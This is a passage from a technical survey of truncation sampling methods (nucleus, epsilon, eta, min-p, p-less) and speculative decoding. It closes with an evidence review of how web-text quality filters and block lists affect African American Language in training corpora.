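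Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that the match does not prove that the models are well calibrated. A model could give rare words too much probability in news and too little in fiction, and the errors would cancel in the average. The match also may not hold for chatbots, because all five models are base models and further training shifts a chatbot's probabilities.

If the tail received too much probability in total, writers would choose removed tokens less often than the model predicts. In all twelve settings they chose them slightly more often, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, although rounding could account for up to half a point of the difference. This raises a difficulty for the idea that the tail is over-represented, since its total probability on human text looks about right. The model may still divide that probability wrongly among individual tokens, giving nonsense some of the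 share that belongs to good rare words. Sampling also compounds such errors, because after one bad token the model has to continue from text that no person would have written.

### Floors and typical sampling

Epsilon sampling removes every token whose probability is below a fixed floor, however many tokens remain. With a floor of 0.02, the garden sentence could end in "wren". Eta sampling, the adaptive version, lowers the floor where many words are plausible.

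In each of the five models, both kinds of floor had a setting that kept fewer candidate tokens on average than nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and excluded 23% to 38% fewer human tokens. With Falcon2-11B, for example, a fixed floor kept 39 candidates on average and excluded 6.2% of human tokens, while nucleus sampling kept 53 and excluded 10.1%.

Part of this advantage comes from removing less probability. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 is a fairer comparison for the floor of 0.0003, since both remove about 4%. Their exclusion rates are close, at 4.7% and 4.2%, but the floor keeps 91 candidates on average, while nucleus sampling keeps 211.

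A fixed floor allows a shorter list of candidates because it never removes a token at one point in a text while keeping a less probable one elsewhere. For a given average number of candidates, it therefore keeps the most probability possible. If writers' choices follow the model's probabilities, it must also exclude the fewest of their words. A shorter list should contain fewer bad tokens too, but the study did not measure that.

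Unlike nucleus sampling, typical sampling first selects the tokens whose surprise is closest to the average under the model's distribution at that point, and adds more until they reach a set share of the probability. At matched settings, its exclusion rate was within 0.1 percentage points of nucleus sampling's in every model. At its strictest setting, it excluded 54.9% of human tokens, more than greedy decoding did, because it can remove even the most probable token as too predictable.

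### From single words to whole passages

At an exclusion rate of 8% per token, a 50-token human-written passage would contain an average of four tokens that the model could not have produced. If exclusions were independent, the chance that the passage contained no excluded tokens would be 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%.

However, exclusions are not independent, because they cluster in passages full of unusual names and technical terms and are rare in formulaic ones. An unusual name may also be excluded at its first mention but easy to predict at its second. Suppose the exclusion rate is 2% per token in half of all passages and 14% in the other half. The average is still 8%, but about 36% of the first group and 0.05% of the second would contain no excluded tokens, or about 18% of all passages. That is twelve times the estimate under independence, but more than four in five passages would still be impossible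 to generate.

These figures are not very worrying, because they concern exact wording. Unrestricted sampling would also almost never reproduce a given 50-token passage, and nucleus sampling may allow a paraphrase of a passage it excludes. In practice, the model loses the ability to produce some individual words that would be apt.

### What the exclusion rate leaves out

The exclusion rate measures whether a model could have produced a writer's words, not the quality of the model's own output. Unrestricted sampling would have a perfect exclusion rate of 0%, yet Holtzman and colleagues found its output incoherent. The rate counts the valid tokens a threshold blocks but not the invalid ones it lets through, and it treats everything a writer wrote as valid, including typing errors. The texts were also all in English, from three genres and at most 256 tokens long, so results could differ for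 dialects, other languages and conversation.

Garcés Arias and colleagues examined one effect on generated text, how easily a classifier can detect it. They generated about 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings, and trained classifiers on two features, predictability and variety of wording. The classifiers scored about 0.97 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One classifier trained only on GPT2-XL's output scored 0.949 on text from five newer models.

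It is less clear whether the excluded words cause this. Switching Qwen2-7B from nucleus sampling to the lowest fixed floor lowered the detection score by 0.14 with one type of classifier and 0.16 with another. With GPT2-XL, the same change lowered the score by about 0.11 with one classifier but raised it slightly with the other, even though it reduced exclusion from 9.2% to 6.1%. A lower detection score also doesn't guarantee better text, since a set of human ratings showed no significant correlation between a text's quality and how machine-like the classifier judged it. Nobody rated the text generated with floors, so the study's case for them rests only on reachability.

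### Top-k and top-p in current models

Users of the leading commercial models have largely lost control of these settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so the settings are unavailable on both. The restriction does not apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when they run without reasoning.

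Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting temperature, top-p or top-k can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also rejects non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts them, since a November 3 note warns that text generated with non-default values might lack Anthropic's watermark. Google ignores all three settings on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says future models will return an error.

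A provider that does not let users set top-p may still apply a cutoff. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, fixes top-p at 0.95 on its Kimi K2.6 service. The default on its earlier Kimi K2 models was 1.0, which excludes nothing. At 0.95, the five models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested excluded about 4% of the tokens in human-written text, though the rate for Kimi could be different. If a provider neither offers the setting nor publishes its value, users cannot tell whether a word is missing because it was improbable or because the cutoff excluded it. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can choose any cutoff, or none.

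## Min-p and other attempts to place the cutoff better

Top-k and nucleus sampling both exclude words that people use, so researchers have tried to place the cutoff better. A perfect cutoff can exist only if the model gives every valid word a higher probability than every invalid one. Most of the newer rules depend on this being roughly true and differ in where they put the cutoff.

### A true distribution plus noise

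Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a model's next-word probabilities as a mixture:

P_model(word) = λ × P_true(word) + (1 − λ) × Q(word)

P_true is the real distribution of the language, Q is noise spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The noise comes from training. The penalty for each word in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model does best to give every word a little probability. On this view, truncation is "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the words whose true probability is above zero.

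The mixture also implies a place to cut, because an invalid word gets all its probability from the noise. If the noise makes up 20% of the total probability and is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each invalid word has a probability of about 0.000004, and any word clearly above that must be valid. Epsilon sampling uses a fixed floor for this reason. But the floors that Hewitt and colleagues tested, from 0.0001 to 0.001, are 25 to 250 times higher. Either real noise is far less even than in the mixture, or the floors remove many valid words, or both.

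A fixed floor also fails where a great many words would fit. With a floor of 0.0009, no more than 1,111 words can ever pass, whereas nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps over ten thousand after the opening word "The". Eta sampling lowers the floor in such places:

floor = the smaller of ε and √ε × e^(−h)

Here h is the entropy of the distribution, and e^(−h) is the probability each word would have in an even choice with the same entropy. With ε = 0.0009, √ε is 0.03. The floor stays at 0.0009 until the model is more uncertain than it would be in an even choice among about 33 words. If it is as uncertain as in an even choice among 1,000 words, the floor drops to 0.03 × 0.001, or 0.00003.

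When the model is nearly certain of the next word, epsilon and eta sampling keep more alternatives than nucleus sampling does. For a document that starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling at 0.95 excludes every other surname, while epsilon and eta sampling allow several. But on a prompt that listed countries with their capitals, nucleus sampling kept only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed words that broke the pattern.

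In a human comparison of long documents from GPT-2 Large, judges found the ending more plausible with eta sampling in 159 cases and with nucleus sampling in 118, with 17 ties. When a prompt ended in a phrase repeated several times, GPT-2 Large kept repeating it in 26% of completions with eta sampling and 47% with nucleus sampling. The methods scored about equally on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. Hewitt and colleagues warn that rules like theirs risk removing a model's ability to discuss rare names and topics, and that it is very hard to tell which kinds of language a cutoff excludes.

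### What a threshold can guarantee

The guarantee that Finlayson and colleagues prove holds even if the noise is uneven. If the model gives every token at least 1/r of its true probability, it gives the valid tokens at least 1/r in total, because their true probabilities sum to one. That leaves at most 1 − 1/r for all the invalid tokens combined, so a threshold at that level removes them all.

The guarantee does not ensure that valid tokens are kept, and with realistic errors the threshold is very high. If the model can underestimate a token's probability by half, r is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, so at most one token can pass. A floor of 0.0009 is safe only if the model never underestimates any token's probability by more than 0.09%. Pythia-2.8B gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that about three in four of Jacobs and Grobol's participants chose. If the human choices reflect the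 true probabilities, r is 3 and the threshold is 0.67, which would exclude the word most people chose. The proof shows that a threshold can work in principle, but it does little to justify the settings in use.

Finlayson and colleagues also designed a method, basis-aware sampling, that can reject a token and keep a less probable one. It exploits the softmax bottleneck, the limit on which probability distributions a model's last layer can produce. That layer holds a fixed set of weights for each token. If training has fully succeeded, the averages of these weights must be the same under the true probabilities as under the model's. The method looks for a distribution that has these same averages but gives the token a probability of zero. If none exists, the token must be valid.

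Their toy example has three tokens with one weight each, and assumes that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's.

| Token | Weight | Model's probability | Highest possible true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The average weight under the model's probabilities is about 0.585. Token A could be invalid, because probabilities of 0.70 for B and 0.30 for C give the same average without it. If C were invalid, A would need a probability of about 0.78 to bring the average down to 0.585, which exceeds its limit of 0.63. If B were invalid, the average could not exceed 0.55. B and C must therefore be valid, so the method keeps C, which the model gives a probability of 0.17, and rejects A, which has 0.33. A plain threshold under the same assumption would be 0.47 and keep only B. The method rejects any token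 it cannot prove valid, so A may still be valid.

In tests with GPT-2, a version combined with eta sampling scored about 2 to 3 points higher on MAUVE (out of 100) than plain eta sampling at strict settings, when both excluded the same share of human-written tokens. Human judges preferred it in 48% of strict-setting comparisons and plain eta sampling in 47%. The full calculation took over a minute. An approximation reduced this to roughly a tenth of a second per token, which is still slow for text generation. With some prompts and strict settings, one variant accepted no tokens.

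### Min-p on flat and peaked distributions

Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, sets the cutoff at a fraction of the top token's probability:

cutoff = p_base × highest probability

"Turning Up the Heat" recommends a p_base of 0.05 to 0.1. In the garden sentence from the previous section, the distribution is fairly flat and "bird" leads with 0.30. A p_base of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 0.03, which just admits "wren". After "Once upon a", where "time" has 0.95, the cutoff rises to 0.095 and only "time" remains.

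*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) removes the need to choose a setting. Its cutoff is the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would match. In the garden sentence this is about 0.175, so only "bird" and "cat" remain. The method was accurate on mathematics and reasoning questions across a wide range of temperatures, but at ordinary temperatures it can be far stricter than nucleus sampling.

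The table applies the rules to both openings, supposing that "midnight" has a probability of 0.002 after "Once upon a".

| Rule | Cutoff in the garden sentence | "wren" (0.03) | Cutoff after "Once upon a" | "midnight" (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon or eta, ε = 0.0009 | 0.0009 | Kept | 0.0009 | Kept |
| Min-p, p_base = 0.1 | 0.03 | Kept | 0.095 | Removed |
| P-less | about 0.175 | Removed | about 0.90 | Removed |

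The rules disagree most when the model is confident, but min-p and nucleus sampling would both exclude every Donald except Trump, because the alternatives have a combined probability of only 0.04. Whether excluding such alternatives is a fault depends on the text. They may be welcome in a story but are probably mistakes in a list of capitals, and the probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

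Min-p's main appeal is its behaviour at high temperatures. A temperature of 3 flattens the distribution by raising every probability to the power of one third. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model chooses the word after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" in a sentence about what causes rainbows. At a temperature of 3, the probability of "light" falls from 98.3% to 34.4%, while "water" rises from 0.1% to 3.4%. Min-p with a p_base of 0.1 keeps only "light" and "sunlight", whereas nucleus sampling also keeps "water", "moisture" and others. But min-p also removes "sunshine", which would have been a valid choice.

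### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported higher accuracy on two benchmarks with Mistral 7B, a small open model. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
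| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy as the temperature rises. But guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so this model was close to chance even at its best. The high-temperature results therefore mostly show that min-p still produced an answer the grader could read. On GSM8K, nucleus sampling at the lowest temperature has the best result in the table.

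Fifty-four people also rated stories written by Llama 3 70B on a scale from 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1 with lenient cutoffs, min-p scored 8.02 for quality and nucleus sampling scored 7.67. The gaps were much wider at strict settings, where nucleus sampling kept only the top 10% of the probability and scored 2.40 for diversity, compared with 5.83 for min-p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original paper had left out a third of the human scores, those for sampling with no cutoff. With the lenient settings and a temperature of 1, sampling with no cutoff had scored 7.96 for quality, almost the same as min-p. They ran 12 statistical tests on the lenient settings, comparing min-p with each alternative on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but after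 a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality at a temperature of 3, against sampling with no cutoff. The original paper had based its claim of a consistent advantage on a single test that pooled all the settings, including the strict ones where nucleus sampling had a poor cutoff.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reran GSM8K on nine models, both as base models and after further training, with 31 temperatures and six cutoffs for each truncation rule. A method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky high score, so they compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. After min-p's developers pointed out that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models in a rerun with the standard format.

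Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores to their paper, withdrawing a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and running a new human study with longer reading time and different cutoffs. They say the new study reinforced their findings, but Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. By their reading of the data, min-p was ahead only at settings where every method scored below its own best, and one min-p score was reported as 7.80 instead of 5.80.

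The reanalysis is more convincing, mainly because it tunes each method equally. Its results still leave a modest use for min-p, which is to limit the loss of quality at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly support this use.

### Where the valid words rank

All these rules fail in the same way if valid and invalid words are mixed together in the ranking. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested for this directly. They count a token as valid if it can still lead to a valid response, and define two properties that a model may have at a given point in a text:

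- Order calibration: every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- Shape calibration: each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses it can lead to.

With order calibration, some cutoff would separate the valid tokens perfectly. With shape calibration, sampling would produce every valid response equally often.

The researchers tested order calibration by forcing the model to continue an unfinished text with each candidate token in turn, then having it complete the response by greedy decoding. A second model graded the results, and a token counted as valid if its completion scored at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality.

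One text was a story that so far contained only the word "In". The token ranked 507th, "ebriated", led to a story that began "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" and scored 10. The next-ranked token was a Chinese word, and its story scored 5. "Darth", ranked 35,007th, led to a story set in Darth Vader's castle that also scored 10. "eeded", ranked 208th, led to "Ineeded to write a story", which scored 7. A cutoff low enough to admit "Darth" would also admit about 35,000 other tokens.

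Each cutoff was measured by its precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain possible. Even when the best cutoff was chosen separately at every position, higher recall meant lower precision, and the trade-off worsened over three successive tokens. Larger models did only slightly better. With precision held at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

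Grading errors may explain some of this mixing. The grader agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, and random labelling errors would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed. But the "Darth" and "eeded" examples are hard to explain as grading errors.

Small losses at each position multiply over a whole response. Suppose a passage has 20 positions where a cutoff strict enough to keep the share of bad tokens below about 5% also removes a tenth of the valid continuations. For 90% of the generated passages to be valid, the cutoff can be looser than this at no more than two positions. At each of the other 18, it keeps at most nine-tenths of the valid continuations. Since 0.9¹⁸ is about 15%, at least 85% of the valid passages become impossible to generate. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that the share of valid responses a model can still produce shrinks exponentially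 with the number of such positions. The theorem applies to any rule that keeps only the highest-ranked tokens, including rules that adapt the cutoff at each position.

To measure the effect of losing these tokens, they built a filter that kept only tokens already graded valid and applied it to the first two tokens of each response. They compared it with the most diverse setting of each ordinary rule that kept at least 80% of responses valid.

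| Filter | Diversity of meaning (higher is more diverse) |
|---|---|
| Valid tokens only | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Nucleus | 0.25 |
| None | 0.25 |

The scores varied a lot, with a spread of 0.11 to 0.15 around each average. The special filter also sampled uniformly from 1,000 valid first tokens, so part of its lead may come from uniform sampling rather than better selection.

Shape calibration is easier to test when all the valid answers are known. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as e^H divided by the number of valid responses, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over those responses. Asked for a random US state, a model that named only Texas and California, equally often, would have an e^H of 2 and a diversity of 2/50, or 0.04. Real models can be nearly as narrow. When asked for a random city anywhere in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered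 "Valparaíso, Chile".

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of valid answers more even, but it also moves probability into the long tail of invalid ones. For the US states, the researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a cutoff set using the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were. With the right temperature, it achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the standard rules failed only because they kept the wrong number of tokens. When the task was to produce random numbers with a limit on their sum, even this cutoff fell short, so the model must have ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

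Their definition of diversity treats all valid responses as equally desirable. This makes sense for random states and digits, but a reader who asks for a story may not want "In cartoons" to be as likely an opening as any other. The mixed ranking they found matters more for placing a cutoff, because no threshold can correct it.

### Adapting the cutoff during long reasoning

In long reasoning, a model may generate tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, so small effects of the cutoff can accumulate. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the cutoff during generation. It keeps every token whose logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature scales all the logits by the same factor, so it does not change which tokens pass. The method increases n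 with the entropy of the distribution, which keeps more tokens where the model is uncertain. A controller either chooses one of ten rates for this increase or switches truncation off.

Dia used the method during reinforcement learning to generate a model's attempts at problems, which the model then trained on. The model had 33 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active at a time. The table shows how results changed compared with no truncation, for three limits on response length.

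| Test | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the percentage-scored tests | +1.9 points | +3.8 points | +5.2 points |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | +3.7 points | +4.0 points | +7.0 points |
| IFBench, strict (following instructions) | +1.9 points | +7.6 points | +10.8 points |
| Codeforces (programming) | −59 Elo | +230 Elo | +212 Elo |

At the shortest limit on Codeforces, the model wrote about 40% more solution text and still did worse, so the loss did not come from cutting programs short. Dia suggests that truncating the token distribution made correct complete programs harder to reach within that limit.

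These results are good evidence for removing the tail in long reasoning, at least for this one model. They don't show that an adaptive cutoff is better than a fixed one, because the adaptive cutoff was compared only with no cutoff. It is also unclear whether the controller can detect when truncation is harmful. Its reward rises with the entropy of the distribution it samples from, and removing the tail always lowers that entropy, so the reward favours switching truncation off even when truncation helps. Dia recommends measuring which words remain reachable, so that such methods do not remove rare but valid tokens unnoticed.

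### Checking a draft model's words

Speculative decoding, a technique for making large models faster, also tests individual tokens by their probability. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model then checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the system accepts it with probability

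min(1, p/q)

At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the words that the draft model made too improbable, in proportion to p − q. Suppose the two models differ as follows:

| Word | Draft model (q) | Target model (p) | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5/6 |
| "cat" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| "wren" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The draft model proposes "bird" 60% of the time and the system accepts five-sixths of those proposals, so "bird" appears 50% of the time. The system replaces the rejected ones, which make up 10% of all proposals, with "wren", the only word to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target model did. This raises the share of "wren" from 10% to 20%, and the final frequencies match the target model's exactly. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* and *Not-a-Bandit* state that this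 holds for any draft model, however poor.

The proof, which *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) credits to Leviathan and colleagues, applies only to this exact rule. Some systems instead draw the replacement from the target model's full distribution, and *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this makes the result only approximate.

In its exact form, then, the check does not make valid words any rarer in the output than if the target model had worked alone. Each rejection does slow generation, because the system discards the rest of the draft.

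Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) show in *Judge Decoding* that the waste can be large. They used GPT-4o, a strong model, to draft answers for Llama-3.1-405B to check, accepting a token only if it was the Llama model's most probable choice. The drafts were good, but the check accepted only about two tokens on average before the first rejection, because the wording differed from what the Llama model would have written. It also rejected a substantial share of the tokens in human-written Wikipedia summaries.

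Bachmann and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to check for correctness. They had noticed that a model's internal state reacts to mistakes. When they forced Llama-3.1-405B to begin with the claim that the capital of France is Berlin, it continued "just kidding, it's actually Paris". They collected 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and marked the mistakes by hand. The answers came from several models so that the classifier would learn to accept correct wording that differed from the target model's own. They trained the classifier, a simple linear one, on the target model's internal states to spot the mistaken tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B drafting for the 405B model, the system ran nine times as fast as the large model alone and maintained that model's quality on a range of benchmarks.

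This gives up the exact guarantee, because some words now appear more often than they would under the target model. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares several ways of relaxing the rule. One accepts any drafted token that passes a probability cutoff, such as min-p, under the target model. In the example above, all three words would pass, so the output would follow the draft model's frequencies. The cutoff may remove absurd words, but it ignores differences in the target model's probabilities for the words that remain. Compared with the target model using min-p by itself, this method lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.67 points on the much harder AIME problems.

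A trained check similar to Bachmann and colleagues' gave a better balance of speed and accuracy than blending the two models' probabilities. It even beat the exact rule on one set of mathematics problems, but its results were less stable elsewhere. On every benchmark, including the programming one, a version trained mostly on mathematics did better than one trained mostly on code, so the check's quality depends heavily on its training examples.

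## Web-text quality filters and African American Language

Nucleus sampling and min-p limit what a trained model can write. Developers apply other filters before training, when they choose the web pages a model will learn from. African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, is a useful test of these filters. It differs from Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and publishers favour, and a filter could easily treat those differences as mistakes.

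### How developers filter web pages

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers discard most of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied standard filters to a random sample of the archive. An English filter left 28.2% of the text, a fuller set of rules called RefinedWeb left 13%, and DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and applies a quality classifier, left 2.1%.

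The crudest filter is a word block list, which removes every page that contains a listed word, regardless of context. It does not use probabilities.

A quality classifier learns to distinguish a source that its developers trust, such as Wikipedia or published books, from ordinary web pages. If it trains on equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier gives a page the score

P(page | trusted source) / [P(page | trusted source) + P(page | ordinary web)]

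A page scores about 0.999 if it is a thousand times more probable as Wikipedia text than as ordinary web text, even if both probabilities are very low.

A perplexity filter ranks pages by how well a language model predicts their wording. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version that uses a small model trained on Wikipedia to predict each word from the previous four. Developers have set the cutoff a third or two-thirds of the way down the ranking. Only the perplexity filter is strictly a likelihood threshold, because the classifier's score depends on a comparison between two sources and the block list uses no model.

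### "He is at home" and "he at home"

AAL speakers can leave out "is" in many sentences. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "he at home". The probabilities below are invented, but a model trained on Wikipedia would have had few examples of "at" straight after "he".

| Word | "He is at home" | "He at home" |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "is" | 0.1 | – |
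| "at" | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| "home" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0000004 | 0.00000008 |
| Perplexity | 40 | 232 |

The AAL sentence is one-fifth as probable, but its perplexity is almost six times as high. Perplexity averages over words, and the shorter sentence has fewer words to offset the one improbable word. If it had four words and the same total probability, its perplexity would be only 59.

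The filter scores whole pages, so a page's score depends on the share of its sentences that leave out "is". A page built from these two sentences would have a perplexity of about 46 if one sentence in ten left out "is", and about 85 if half of them did. With a cutoff of 60, the filter would keep a news report that quotes an AAL speaker but remove a page written by one.

### The C4 block list

The best-known figures on filtering and African American Language come from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a study of C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. C4's makers had removed every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a block list first used to keep such words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the block list, and sorted the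 pages by dialect using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

The block list removed 42% of the documents classed as AAL and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. It checked pages for listed words and did not measure likelihood, so it would keep a page full of sentences like "he at home" if none of the words were listed, and remove a page written entirely in SAE if it used the word "sex".

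The block list was also poor at detecting obscenity. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. One listed word is a reclaimed slur that is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it, which may explain some of the gap between dialects. Dodge and colleagues advise against using block lists at all.

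The block list also changed how common some grammatical features were in the AAL that remained. Deas and colleagues ran an automatic detector for 17 features of AAL grammar on the text before and after filtering. The missing "is" was the feature detected most often before filtering, but it was far less common in C4, the filtered version.

### How much AAL the corpora contain

Deas and colleagues used the same dialect classifier on 12 open training corpora, with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of strictly educational text, as a baseline.

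| Corpus | Documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the block list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (baseline) | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, has the highest percentage, and the heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu has the lowest. The corpora also differ in their sources, so the differences can't all be attributed to filtering. The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb, Olmo-mix and DCLM-Baseline are estimates from samples, and the RedPajama-v2 figure is particularly rough. Its margin of error is 0.09 percentage points, and the document counts given beside the figure would imply about 0.39%.

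The classifier is a bigger problem. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 of the C4 texts it selected.

| Classifier's probability that a text is AAL | Texts in which annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often at higher confidence scores. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Because the classifier was trained on tweets, it presumably also misses some AAL on web pages, so the true shares could be lower or higher than those in the table. The 42% removal rate for C4 has the same weakness because the category it describes includes a good deal of text that isn't AAL.

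Even genuine features of AAL often appeared in unusual contexts. About 12% of the documents classed as AAL in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which is probably an underestimate because the comparison missed variant spellings. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others were social media posts by companies trying to sound cool, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

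The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These figures deserve little weight because the annotators barely agreed on what was inappropriate and agreed no better than chance on what reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher without the block list, so the list did remove some of the text its makers wanted to exclude.

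### Sixteen filters on the same pages

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters, including an English detector, a toxicity classifier, a range of quality classifiers, a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia, and systems that prompt a language model to rate a text. The test pages came from RedPajama-v2. The dialect classifier had rated half of them at least 80% likely to be AAL and the other half at least 80% likely to be white-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages lower average scores and would therefore be more likely to remove them.

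This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers compared average scores without applying a cutoff, so the test doesn't show how many pages a filter would remove. The AAL pages came from the range in which annotators had found AAL features in fewer than a third of C4 texts, so many of them may not have contained AAL, and a filter should give low scores to any that were lists of search terms. The white-aligned pages were also about 50% longer. Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages score higher on every model-based filter they tested except the perplexity filter, so length could explain part of the difference.

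Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that learned to recognise Wikipedia: the "Wikipedia-like" classifier used for RedPajama and another that separates Wikipedia from RefinedWeb pages. This fits poorly with a common account of quality filtering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), for example, argues that a Wikipedia standard mainly preserves SAE in a neutral, semi-formal style. Topic may explain the discrepancy. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, and Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier favours pages about music. Pages that the dialect classifier selected because they name rappers could score well for the same reason.

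Deas and colleagues do not single out the perplexity filter in their discussion, so we can learn little about likelihood gates in particular from their count of 13. *AboutMe* provides some indirect evidence. Across 50 topics, the perplexity filter's scores correlated much more closely with those of an English detector (rank correlation 0.86) than with those of a classifier trained on Wikipedia (0.38). Language filters were among those that gave AAL lower scores, so the perplexity filter might well do so too, though a correlation across topics is much weaker evidence than a test on dialect would be.

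In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared filter scores for AAL from interviews, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics, so everyday spoken AAL did not generally receive the lowest scores. However, the experiment had no matching set of SAE interviews, and transcripts of ordinary conversation are rare on the web.

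### Whose web pages the filters remove

Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and identified the owners' interests, occupations and locations from what they wrote there, without classifying anyone's dialect. They ran ten filters on one other page from each site. For most of the model-based filters, they looked at which pages would remain if only the top 10% were kept, and which would be removed if the bottom 10% were cut.

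| Filter | Topics most often kept in the top 10% | Topics most often cut in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | Law (24%), research and universities (20%) | Women's fashion (24%), online stores (23%) |
| Wikipedia classifier | Research and universities (26%), film production (25%) | Cleaning services (22%), homes (20%) |
| Classifier for pages linked from Reddit | News and media (32%), writing and books (20%) | Real estate (20%), homes (18%) |

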